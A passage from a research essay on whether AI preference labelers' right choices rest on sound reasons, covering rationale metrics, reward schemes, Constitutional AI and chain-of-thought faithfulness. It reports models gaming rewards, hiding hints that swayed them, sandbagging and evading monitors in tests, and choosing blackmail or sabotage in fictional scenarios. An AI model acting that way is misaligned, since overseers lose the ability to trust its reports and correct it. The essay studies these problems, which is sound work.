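$P$ is the share of the model's key arguments that match one of the human's, and $R$ is the share of the human's key arguments that the model found. In the training experiments, a critique counts as sound only if its score is above 0.5.

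This standard can reject a good critique. If the human names a fatal error, such as a harmful statement, only that error counts from the human's critique. Suppose the model's critique lists the same error and two other serious faults that are also real. It is more complete than the human's critique, but $P$ is 1/3, $R$ is 1, and the score is exactly 0.5, so it fails.

The researchers tested the method on 49 critiques that they had labeled by hand. The table shows how many times each grading model agreed with their labels:

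| Grading model | Judging the critique directly | Comparing its key arguments with the human's |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 36 of 49 |

Gemini's score of 45 out of 49 is good, but with so small a sample, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Suppose it labels 26% of critiques as flawed. If it misjudges 8% of both sound and flawed critiques, about 21% are actually flawed. If it misjudges 19% of both, about 11% are.

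The middle column is relevant to whether one model can check another's reasons. Without a human critique to compare, GPT-5 mini did no better than chance and GPT-4o mini did much worse. GPT-4o mini could score that low if it approved nearly every critique and most of the 49 were flawed. In the Polish exam study, GPT-4o also accepted legal reasoning that the examiners rejected.

### An advertisement and four human reasons

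Binghai Wang, Yantao Liu and colleagues (2026) use a finer measure in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They had GPT-5 split the human explanations for 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into separate reasons, an average of 4.4 per pair. Each model they tested listed its five most important reasons before choosing. Another model then matched the two lists, scoring each match from 0 (missing or contradicted) to 1 (fully present). Each reason from the tested model can match only one human reason, so a single vague remark can't count several times.

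They call the result rationale consistency:

$$\text{rationale consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

$N$ is the number of pairs, $H_k$ is the number of human reasons for pair $k$, and $S_k$ is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching gives. The measure is the average share of the human reasons that the model also gave.

In one pair, a user asks for advertisements for something called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a "count limit" of 100. People preferred response B and gave four reasons:

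- Response A never mentions Tips.
- It uses hashtags, which don't suit the advertisements.
- It goes over 100 characters.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o3-mini both chose B. The larger model matched three of the four reasons by pointing out the missing name, the broken limit and B's own omission. The smaller one matched none of them and instead praised B for its emoji, its clearly labeled options and its heading, which describes the advertisements as "Under 100 Characters".

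The remark about the heading shows that o3-mini relied on a promise of short advertisements without counting characters. Three of response A's four slogans do exceed 100 characters, but only if the hashtags are included. If response B had made the same promise and broken it, o3-mini would probably have given the same reason.

The best of 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Although o3-mini chose the preferred response about as often as o3 did, its consistency was almost 50% lower.

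Binghai Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model behaving well during training so that its developers won't change its goals. The study shows that o3-mini gave poor reasons for a right choice, but nothing in it suggests that the model had a hidden goal or was trying to mislead anyone.

### Why 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the reasons are flawed

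Rationale consistency measures how many of the human reasons a model finds, so a low score can have several causes besides bad reasoning.

A valid reason scores zero if no annotator listed it. In another pair, a user wants a list of moves for a video game character named Valencia. Response B misspells her name as "Valcia" and says "novelists" instead of "movelist". One model cited both mistakes and scored zero because the annotators had listed other faults, although the paper's own notes on the response mark both as typos.

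Some of the human reasons also count against the preferred response. In the advertising example, B doesn't mention playing in advance, which is a reason to prefer A. If a model's only stated reasons were that A breaks the limit and omits the product's name, both would be good reasons for choosing B, but the model would score 50%.

People might not score much above 0.4 themselves, because the human list combines comments from several annotators, who often notice different things. For a question about the television series *Continuum*, the paper prints comments from three people and the list of four reasons drawn from them. Judging by those comments, one person contributed two of the reasons and the others one each. Scored like a model, they would get 50%, 25% and 25%. Binghai Wang and colleagues don't report how well one annotator matches the others, which we would need to know to interpret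 0.4.

The measure can also be too generous, since a false reason lowers the score only if it replaces a better one. One model recommended a command-line option that, according to the annotators, doesn't exist, and it still scored 25% for recognizing a problem with the other response. The average also includes pairs where the model chose the wrong response, so it can't be converted into the share of right choices made for flawed reasons.

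The comparison between models is more trustworthy than their absolute scores. The scores hardly changed when DeepSeek-R1 did the matching instead of a weaker Qwen model. The models also ranked similarly on 207 pairs of creative writing with different annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85). These checks show that the measure is stable, but it could still consistently miss valid reasons.

### The same model at 26% and 12%

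Lai and colleagues ask a simpler question: does the critique identify what actually makes one response better? Their measure, which they call spurious correctness, is the flawed share as defined here. These are some of their results on HelpSteer3:

| Model | Right choices | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 12.4% |
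| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12.4% is less than half the figure Zongqi Wang and colleagues found, probably in part because the matching rules differ. In this study, a critique has to cover the deciding factors but apparently isn't penalized for mentioning others. The reference reasons also differ, because Gemini 3 Pro merged the annotators' comments into a single explanation. Gemini 3 Pro also graded the critiques, including its own, so its 5.6% may be too low.

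The models differ much less in their choices than in their reasons. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B made almost the same number of right choices, but RRM-32B's flawed share was 19 points higher. Lai and colleagues then used each as the reward model to train a smaller model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. That model probably got worse because it learned to produce whatever superficial features RRM-32B rewarded. The two reward models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish this, but it suggests that flawed reasons can do damage even when most of the choices are right.

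Researchers can avoid the problem of unlisted reasons by planting the error themselves. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Wenqi Li, Bin Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a sound answer and a subtly flawed one to questions from six sources, including a set of professional law questions. When a judge chose the right answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided whether the judge's explanation identified the relevant difference or merely restated the choice. On 245 hard pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations failed this check 16.7% of the time, and those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 55.6% of the time. The researchers selected these pairs because at least one judge had chosen wrongly, so the failure rates are probably higher than on ordinary pairs. The rates also combine all six sources, so they aren't specific to law.

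In that study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on the hard pairs, at 89.7%, but it chose correctly just 59.2% of the time when the flawed answer's only fault was a missing qualification. This result is especially relevant to legal rules with exceptions. The contested answers in the Thai bar study had the same kind of fault, a missing qualification.

Checking that a labeler's reasons support its choice isn't enough, because a labeler can argue coherently for a bad choice. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, used a program to infer a verdict from each judge's rationale alone. When a judge's verdict was wrong, the rationale pointed to that same verdict 65.8% of the time. Presumably a labeler can also argue coherently for a good choice that it made by luck.

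### Rewarding reasons only when the choice is right

All three HelpSteer3 studies change the training reward to improve the labelers' reasons. Unlike the Thai examiners' scheme, their rewards give no credit for good reasons behind a wrong choice.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues add a bonus to the usual reward for a right choice:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the choice is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{critique}} & \text{if the choice is right} \end{cases}$$

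$R_{\text{critique}}$ is 1 for a sound critique and 0 for a flawed one, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. Binghai Wang and colleagues multiply instead:

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{choice}}$$

$R_{\text{choice}}$ is 1 or 0. $R_{\text{reasons}}$ is higher when the model matches more of the human reasons and when those matches come earlier in its list. For example, a model that matches three of four human reasons with its first three gets 0.75, but if it lists an unmatched reason before those three, it gets about 0.48. Lai and colleagues use a stricter version, which is 1 if both the choice and the reasons are right and 0 otherwise.

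| Model's answer | Outcome-only training | Zongqi Wang and colleagues | Binghai Wang and colleagues | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right choice, no sound reason | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right choice, sound reasons | 1 | 1 + λ | up to 1 | 1 |

The difference in the middle row matters because the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose that out of eight answers, four are wrong, two are right with flawed reasons, and two are right with sound reasons. With $\lambda$ at 1, the average reward under the bonus scheme is 0.75, so the flawed answers, which get 1, become more likely. Under the other two schemes they get 0, like the wrong answers, and become less likely. If all eight choices are right, the bonus scheme also makes the flawed answers less likely, whereas outcome-only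 training treats all eight alike.

Both Wang studies found that rewarding good reasons worked less well when the model didn't also have to make the right choice. Binghai Wang and colleagues found that a model rewarded only for its reasons began to make choices that contradicted them. Zongqi Wang and colleagues found that wrong choices nearly always came with flawed critiques, so they offered little good reasoning to reward. Their measure made this result likely, though, because it compared each critique with a human one, and a critique that argues for the wrong response will rarely match.

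### How much the new rewards helped

Outcome-only training made the reasons worse in the study by Binghai Wang and colleagues, and their own method made them better. The table shows rationale consistency before and after training:

| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Outcome-only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Choice and reasons together | 37.2% | 25.3% |

The paper's introduction describes an improvement from 25% to 37%, but the 25% is the untrained model's score. Compared with outcome-only training, the gain on HelpSteer3 is 16 points. The new method trains directly on this measure with HelpSteer3 data, so some gain there is unsurprising. On creative writing, it scored only 1.4 points higher than the untrained model, though it avoided the drop that outcome-only training caused.

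They also had DeepSeek-R1 label common faults in the reasons. Under outcome-only training, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the new reward, it fell to almost zero. Part of that drop occurred because GPT-5 kept only criticisms when it prepared the human lists, so a model that learned to match them would stop praising.

The new reward also improved choices on other benchmarks, which is the better test. Averaged over two of these benchmarks, accuracy rose from 76.8% with outcome-only training to 82.9% with the new reward for a 14-billion-parameter model, and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one. When the larger reward model was then used to train another model, that model's creative writing score rose from 62.0% to 69.1%. Its score on hard prompts rose by two points, which is within the margin of error.

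The bonus scheme brought a smaller gain. Zongqi Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy of 64.8% for their 7-billion-parameter model, against 61.6% without the bonus. But the seven scores behind the 64.8% figure actually average 63.4%, so the gain is about two points instead of three. The effect on later training was clearer. Four judge models compared responses from two models, one trained with the new reward model and the other with the outcome-only reward model. They preferred the first model's responses 52% of the time and the second's 39%, and called the rest ties.

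Lai and colleagues report that their larger model's flawed share was 40.0% before training, 46.9% after outcome-only training and 29.2% after training on choices and reasons together. Their smaller model's share barely changed with outcome-only training (45.8% before and 44.6% after), so such training doesn't always raise it. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for both training and testing, so some of the improvement may consist of learning to explain choices as Gemini does.

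These methods need human explanations or a model's imitation of them, but most preference data contain only choices. Zongqi Wang and colleagues had human critiques for about 36,000 of their 164,000 training pairs. For the rest, they used a second model to predict how good each critique was, and they kept updating that model as the reward model changed. In a smaller experiment, they rewarded critiques only for pairs that had human ones and rewarded choices alone for the rest. This did worse than ignoring the critiques.

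Models can also exploit a reward for reasons. When Zongqi Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of human arguments it found, it listed as many arguments as it could. After they switched to the F1 score, it eventually learned to repeat the same argument, so they told the grading model to give repetitive critiques a zero.

### What the legal reward models add

Two projects from 2026 apply reward models to Chinese legal text, but neither measures how often a right choice rests on wrong reasoning. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, collected 1,331 pairs of responses to legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the better response most often, in 86.9% of cases. If all its mistakes were random guesses between the two responses, we would expect about as many guesses to have been right, which would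 be about 15% of its right choices.

The benchmark scores only the judge's choice, and it defines the better response mainly by its outcome. Most responses contain an analysis followed by a final output. The law students who checked the pairs were told to judge mainly the final output, and to compare the analyses only if the outputs were close in quality. A response with a right conclusion and a bad analysis can therefore beat one with a sound analysis and a slightly worse conclusion. A reward model trained on such pairs would learn to make the same choice.

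Giving the judges a reference answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy to 91.8% and GPT-5.2's from 80.5% to 88.7%. This helps with labeling, but it doesn't show that the judges reasoned better about the law, since a judge given the answer can often just compare conclusions. Having the judges write their own rubrics first helped little, and Kimi K2.5's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' rubrics were too generic, with criteria such as clarity and completeness instead of the specific legal issues. An AI labeler that has to turn a broad principle into specific tests might have the same difficulty.

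Measuring the flawed share would need little new material. The prompt already includes an instruction for each judge to explain its choice briefly, and each task has a rubric written by legal annotators. Lawyers could take Claude's right choices and check whether its explanations include the differences that matter under the rubric.

*LexReward*, by Cai and colleagues, concerns models that write legal answers instead of comparing them. It shows what an outcome-only reward does to the reasoning in those answers. In one experiment, they first trained a model on examples of Chinese civil cases and then trained it further with one of two rewards, either for the final outcome or for the quality of the reasoning chain. An LLM judge scored the results on 1,000 test cases:

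| Training | Final judgment | Legal basis | Overall, seven aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 36.1 | 39.4 | 56.0 |
| Plus outcome reward | 37.6 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Plus reasoning reward | 38.5 | 39.6 | 56.4 |

Training with the outcome reward improved the model's judgments by 1.6 points but made its choice of statutes 1.5 points worse. The reasoning reward improved the judgments slightly more without making the choice of statutes worse. These differences are small and come from one training run for each reward, so a repeat could rank the rewards differently. The outcome reward could not penalize the worse choice of statutes, because it gave a right judgment the same score whether the statute was right or wrong.

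## What constitutional training does with a labeler's verdict and rationale

In the original form of constitutional training, a labeler's reasons influence the trained model only through the label. Two labelers who chose the same responses with the same confidence would produce the same model, even if one had good reasons and the other had bad ones. Some newer methods also train on the reasons, so flawed reasons can do harm even when the label is right.

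### From a principle to a score

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harmful answers without using any human labels for harm. Instead, they wrote sixteen principles and had a language model apply them. The labeling worked like this:

1. An early version of the assistant writes two responses to a prompt that tries to draw out something harmful.
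2. A program picks one of the sixteen principles at random. One of them asks which response is less harmful and favors what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say.
3. The labeler reads the conversation, the principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B). In one version of the method it writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in the other it answers at once.
4. The program records how probable the labeler finds each answer and rescales the two figures to add up to 100%. If the labeler gives (A) 45% and (B) 15%, the label is 75% for A and 25% for B.
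5. A preference model trains on these labels. It learns to give each response a score, with higher scores for the kind of response that the labeler favored.
6. The assistant writes new responses, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Training does not use the principle or the reasoning after step 4. The preference model receives the conversation, the two responses and the percentages, and the assistant learns only from the scores of its own new responses.

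Written reasoning improved the larger models' choices on a set of 438 test comparisons, but it made their probabilities overconfident. The reasoning usually ends by naming the better response, so the labeler gives that response a probability near 100%, however close the case was. Bai and colleagues found that training went better when they limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

That limit discards most of what the reasoning said about the strength of the case. In the usual design of a preference model, a label that gives response A a probability of $p$ asks for this gap between the two scores:

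$$s_A - s_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A label of 99% trains the model toward a score gap of 4.6 between the two responses, and a label of 60% trains it toward a gap of 0.4. With the limit, a labeler that is 99% sure and one that is 65% sure both produce a label of 60%. For most comparisons, the label therefore keeps only one thing from the rationale, which is the response it favored.

Choosing principles at random limits the harm from misreading one of them. With 182,831 labels and sixteen principles, each principle applies to about 11,400 labels, so a labeler that misread one principle could get only those labels wrong as a result. However, many of the principles were similar enough that the labeler might misread several in the same way.

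An earlier stage of the method discards written reasons too. The model criticizes its own response according to a principle and rewrites it, and Bai and colleagues then train on the rewrite without the critique. They found that their largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its rewrites were generally less harmful than the original responses. When they asked for a rewrite without a critique, large models did almost as well. The inaccurate critiques therefore probably did little harm, because the rewrites hardly depended on them.

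### Training on the reasons

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) criticizes constitutional methods for training only on the labels, which leaves the model to work out the rules from examples. In OpenAI's alternative, a model gets the relevant safety policy with each request. It writes out reasoning that refers to the policy, then a response. A reward model with access to the policy filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the request, reasoning and response. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses the same method to pass reasoning from a stronger model to a weaker one.

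Since the policy is no longer in the prompt, the trained model has to learn it from the reasoning. If the reasoning misstates the policy, the model learns the misstated version, even if the response is right. The filter can prevent this only if it checks the reasoning as well as the response.

Anthropic's methods have also changed since 2022. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including model responses and rankings of possible responses. It didn't say in the announcement whether the reasons behind the rankings are also used for training.

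Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, offer the best evidence that reasons matter as training text. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and measured how often it did so. They then trained it on various sets of examples in which an assistant behaved well:

| Training examples | Harmful actions afterward |
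|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Right actions in similar situations | 15% |
| Right actions, with fuller reasoning about ethics | about 3% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas, first draft | 19% |
| The same advice, rewritten to fit the constitution | about 1% |

In the second and third rows, the assistant always did the right thing, but the examples in the third row more often explained why. To get those examples, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions about ethics and honesty to the prompt while the model wrote them, then removed the instructions before training. "Reasons" here means the explanation a user would see, since the team had switched off the model's private reasoning.

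The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reasons, because the added instructions may have changed the tone of the responses and the rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the explanation. It also didn't include a model trained on right actions with wrong reasons, so it doesn't measure how much harm a flawed rationale does. But if a good explanation can change behavior this much, a bad one probably has some effect too.

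### What a flaw costs in each use

A developer can use a rationale as a step toward the label, as training text, or as a record for people to audit. Suppose the label is right and the rationale is flawed:

| Use of the rationale | Effect of the flaw |
|---|---|
| Step toward the label | None on this label, but the same mistake can produce wrong labels in other cases |
| Training text | The trained model learns the flaw |
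| Record for human audit | It exposes the mistake if the labeler really reasoned that way, and misleads the auditor if not |

The last row is the least obvious. For an audit, a flaw that the auditor can see is better than a sound explanation that had nothing to do with the labeler's choice. If a labeler prefers response A because it is longer, and says so, its reason is bad but honestly reported. An auditor who reads it can correct the labeler before it chooses a worse response for being longer. If the labeler instead writes that A is less harmful, and A happens to be less harmful, the rationale contains no error and the auditor learns nothing about the labeler's preference for length.

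The uses can also conflict. A developer who wants good training text will delete flawed rationales or reward sound ones. If this only teaches the labeler to write better explanations for the same choices, its mistakes become harder to find.

### Reading the diversity rule backwards

How much harm a flawed reasoning step does depends on which cases the labeler sees. Diversity jurisdiction, for example, requires parties from different states and more than $75,000 at stake. Suppose a labeler compares two responses, one saying that a federal court has jurisdiction and the other that it doesn't. The labeler applies the $75,000 requirement correctly but reverses the other one, reasoning that the parties must come from the same state, as GPT-3.5 once wrote in LegalBench.

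When the amount is too small, the real rule and the backwards one both lead to "no jurisdiction", so the labeler picks the right response. When the amount is large enough, the answer depends on the parties' states, and the labeler always picks the wrong response. Its accuracy therefore equals the share of cases in which the amount is too small.

The table shows 1,000 comparisons from each of two mixes of cases. It assumes that half of the cases with a large enough amount involve parties from different states:

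| Case | Labeler's choice | Amount too small in 80% | Amount too small in 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount too small | No jurisdiction (right) | 800 | 400 |
| Amount large enough, different states | No jurisdiction (wrong) | 100 | 300 |
| Amount large enough, same state | Jurisdiction (wrong) | 100 | 300 |
| Right labels | | 80% | 40% |

The labeler hasn't changed, but its accuracy has halved. A developer who tested it on the first mix and then used it on the second would get mostly wrong labels. Even the 80% is worse than it looks, because a labeler that always chose "no jurisdiction" would be right 90% of the time on the first mix and 70% on the second.

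If the labeler states its rule in every rationale, the flawed share is 100% on both mixes. The developer could have detected the problem from that share, but not from the labeler's accuracy on the first mix.

The pattern of a labeler's errors matters as much as their number. Suppose another labeler understands the rule but picks the wrong response at random 20% of the time. On the first mix, both labelers are 80% accurate. The one that errs at random is still right in most cases of every type, so a preference model trained on many of its labels can learn the real rule. The other is wrong in every case where the amount is large enough, and a preference model trained on its labels would learn the rule backwards.

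Checking labels alone can miss this kind of mistake. If the amount were too small in 98% of cases, and the labels were wrong only in the other 2%, a random sample of 50 labels would have a 36% chance of containing no errors. Reading one rationale would reveal the problem if the labeler wrote down the rule it was using.

Real labelers are unlikely to be so consistent. If a labeler reverses the condition in only a fraction $e$ of cases, at random, and the amount is too small in a fraction $f$ of them, then

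$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e(1-f)$$

When $e$ is 10%, accuracy is 98% on the first mix and 94% on the second. Occasional lapses lower accuracy only a little on either mix, so a developer needs to know whether a flawed rationale reflects an occasional lapse or a habit.

The same thing can happen with principles about harm, though their conditions are rarely this clear. A labeler that treats "less harmful" as "more reassuring" will do well as long as the harmful responses in its data are never reassuring. Bai and colleagues noticed that assistants trained for too long added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts. The preference model had evidently come to reward these phrases. Nobody traced this to the labelers' reasons, so the fault may have arisen later in training.

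### Hints that models use without mentioning

Reading rationales helps only if they reflect how the labeler decided, a property known as faithfulness. To test it, researchers often plant a hint in a question and, if the model follows the hint, check whether the model's explanation shows this. Most of this work concerns reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (January 2025) reported that reasoning models mentioned such cues far more often than other models did. But later that year, Chen and colleagues put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%, according to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

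Young then repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each type of hint. The hint always pointed to the same wrong option. If the model switched to that option, Young counted it as influenced, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. This happened in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced answers. The lowest rate for any model was 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and the highest was 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The type of hint made a large difference as well:

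| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access to the answer key | 79.4% |

An AI labeler is more likely to encounter the kinds of hint in the top two rows than a leaked answer key. The user in a conversation may cite an expert, or one of the responses may agree with the model's own earlier output. Models disclosed these kinds of hint least often.

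These rates, like the flawed share, depend heavily on who judges the reasoning. Young also tried a method that counted an answer as faithful if it contained a telltale phrase, and asked a panel of models about the rest. By that method the overall rate was 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's opinion was 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under the stricter judge. A model can mention the professor, discuss the question at length, and give the professor's answer without saying that the opinion decided its answer. The stricter judge looked for evidence that the answer depended on the hint.

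DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgment rate was 74.8% in this study, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Because the rate depends so much on the setup, we can't infer R1's rate in other work from either figure.

Every hint in Young's experiment pointed to a wrong option, so the results are mainly about wrong verdicts. A model may well be less likely to acknowledge a hint that leads to the right verdict, since it can usually find a respectable argument for a right answer. Cornish and Rogers found a similar pattern when they tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. Young reports that the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that result holds for other models and tasks, rationales are least faithful when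 the verdict is right and nobody has a reason to check them.

Outcome-only training may make a model's stated reasoning less reliable. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, but disclosed this in under 2% of cases.

An auditor may also see only part of what the model wrote. Young searched for keywords connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the private chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young infers that models systematically suppress acknowledgment of the hint. But final answers may omit it because they are short and focus on the subject rather than on how the model reached its conclusion. Either way, an auditor who reads only the final answer will miss most of the hints that influenced the model.

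Companies can read their own models' private reasoning, but it may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. These tests were mostly adversarial, and overall the model violated safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

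Hint experiments test only whether a model discloses one outside influence. Another method is to cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake into it and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the answer didn't depend much on the reasoning. Young cites Lanham and colleagues, who did this with Claude models and found that the effect varied greatly from task to task. A developer would therefore have to run the test on labeling itself.

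### "Likely Yes"

A faithful rationale can show that the model was guessing. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling LLMs for Legal Reasoning*, Yu, Gan and colleagues (2025) read DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought on legal tasks it got wrong. In one LegalBench task, R1 had to decide whether a cited case, *Lovern v. Edwards*, supports a legal statement about what a reasonable jury could find. It noted that it didn't have the details of the case, supposed that courts commonly cite it on summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), and concluded that "the answer is likely Yes."

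That answer was wrong. If the case had supported the statement, the same guess would have earned full credit, and the visible answer would have been only "yes". R1 expressed its uncertainty in its private reasoning, but the task required only the verdict.

In another task, models must decide whether a judge's conduct violates New York's judicial ethics rules. In one case, R1 considered whether judges can ignore a statute they believe is unconstitutional and decided "Probably not." In another, it vaguely recalled a rule against judges appearing before other judges in the same county, then added that if both were part-time, "maybe it's okay." R1 tried to reconstruct the rules from memory, and Yu and colleagues found that it sometimes invented them.

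All these examples come from wrong answers, so the study doesn't show how many right answers rested on similar guesses. If every error was a failed guess, as in the earlier estimates of luck, lucky guesses would make up 27% of R1's right answers on citations (23 of 85) and 30% on ethics (67 of 225). Both estimates are probably too high, because some errors came from confident misunderstandings. For instance, R1 rejected a citation to *Gunn v. Minton* after a detailed but mistaken account of what the case covers.

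A labeler that reasoned this way would produce a label that didn't reflect its uncertainty. "Likely Yes" might mean 60%, but once the labeler has written a conclusion, its probability for that answer rises toward 100%. Bai and colleagues had this problem with written reasoning. Capping the probability at 60% would happen to suit this case, but it would also give 60% to cases in which the labeler had the law right.

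### When the judgment is better than the explanation

One objection is that a good judgment can come with a bad explanation. An experienced lawyer may sense at once that a contract clause is dangerous but explain the danger poorly. If labelers are like that, flawed rationales are a problem with their writing, and the labels are still sound.

The reply is sometimes right. GPT-3.5 once stated the diversity rule backwards but probably didn't apply it that way. The reply also fits the inaccurate critiques in Constitutional AI, which still led to less harmful responses.

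It is more plausible that a mistake in the reasons leaves the label unchanged when the labeler states its verdict first. If the labeler reasons first, as in the step-by-step version of Constitutional AI, a mistake in the reasoning can change the label. R1's guess about *Lovern v. Edwards* could affect its answer in this way, because the answer followed directly from what R1 assumed about the case.

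A developer can test the reply on cases where the stated reason and the real rule give different answers. For the labeler that writes the diversity rule backwards, these are the cases with more than $75,000 at stake. If it still labels them correctly, its judgment is better than its explanation, but if it gets them wrong, the explanation accurately described how it decides and the earlier right labels were luck. The comparison with an experienced lawyer assumes that someone has already run this test, because the lawyer's reputation comes from many different cases, whereas a labeler's accuracy may come from a single mix of cases.

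There is some broader evidence on how often flawed reasoning and right answers go together. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o look for failures such as invalid inferences, skipped steps and factual errors in the reasoning of small models. They then calculated how often an answer was right although its reasoning contained at least one failure:

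| Test | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| Logic (LogiQA2) | 11.1% | 24.5% |
| Knowledge of many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 16.8% | 6.3% |

Most answers with flawed reasoning were wrong, which we wouldn't expect if the flaws were only in the explanations. But GPT-4o had the correct answers, so it may have checked the reasoning more strictly when a model's answer was wrong. Some of the right answers in the table also don't support the reply, because the models corrected a mistake before answering or guessed correctly.

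The study suggests that overconfidence in a rationale could help an auditor find lucky guesses. GPT-4o judged that the model's confidence matched the strength of its reasoning in 95.9% of the text-only answers with sound reasoning, but in only 3.4% of the lucky guesses. GPT-4o also judged whether the reasoning was sound, so after finding it weak, it may have been quick to call the confidence excessive. If the pattern holds when separate judges make the two assessments, auditors could start with the rationales that express more confidence than their reasoning supports.
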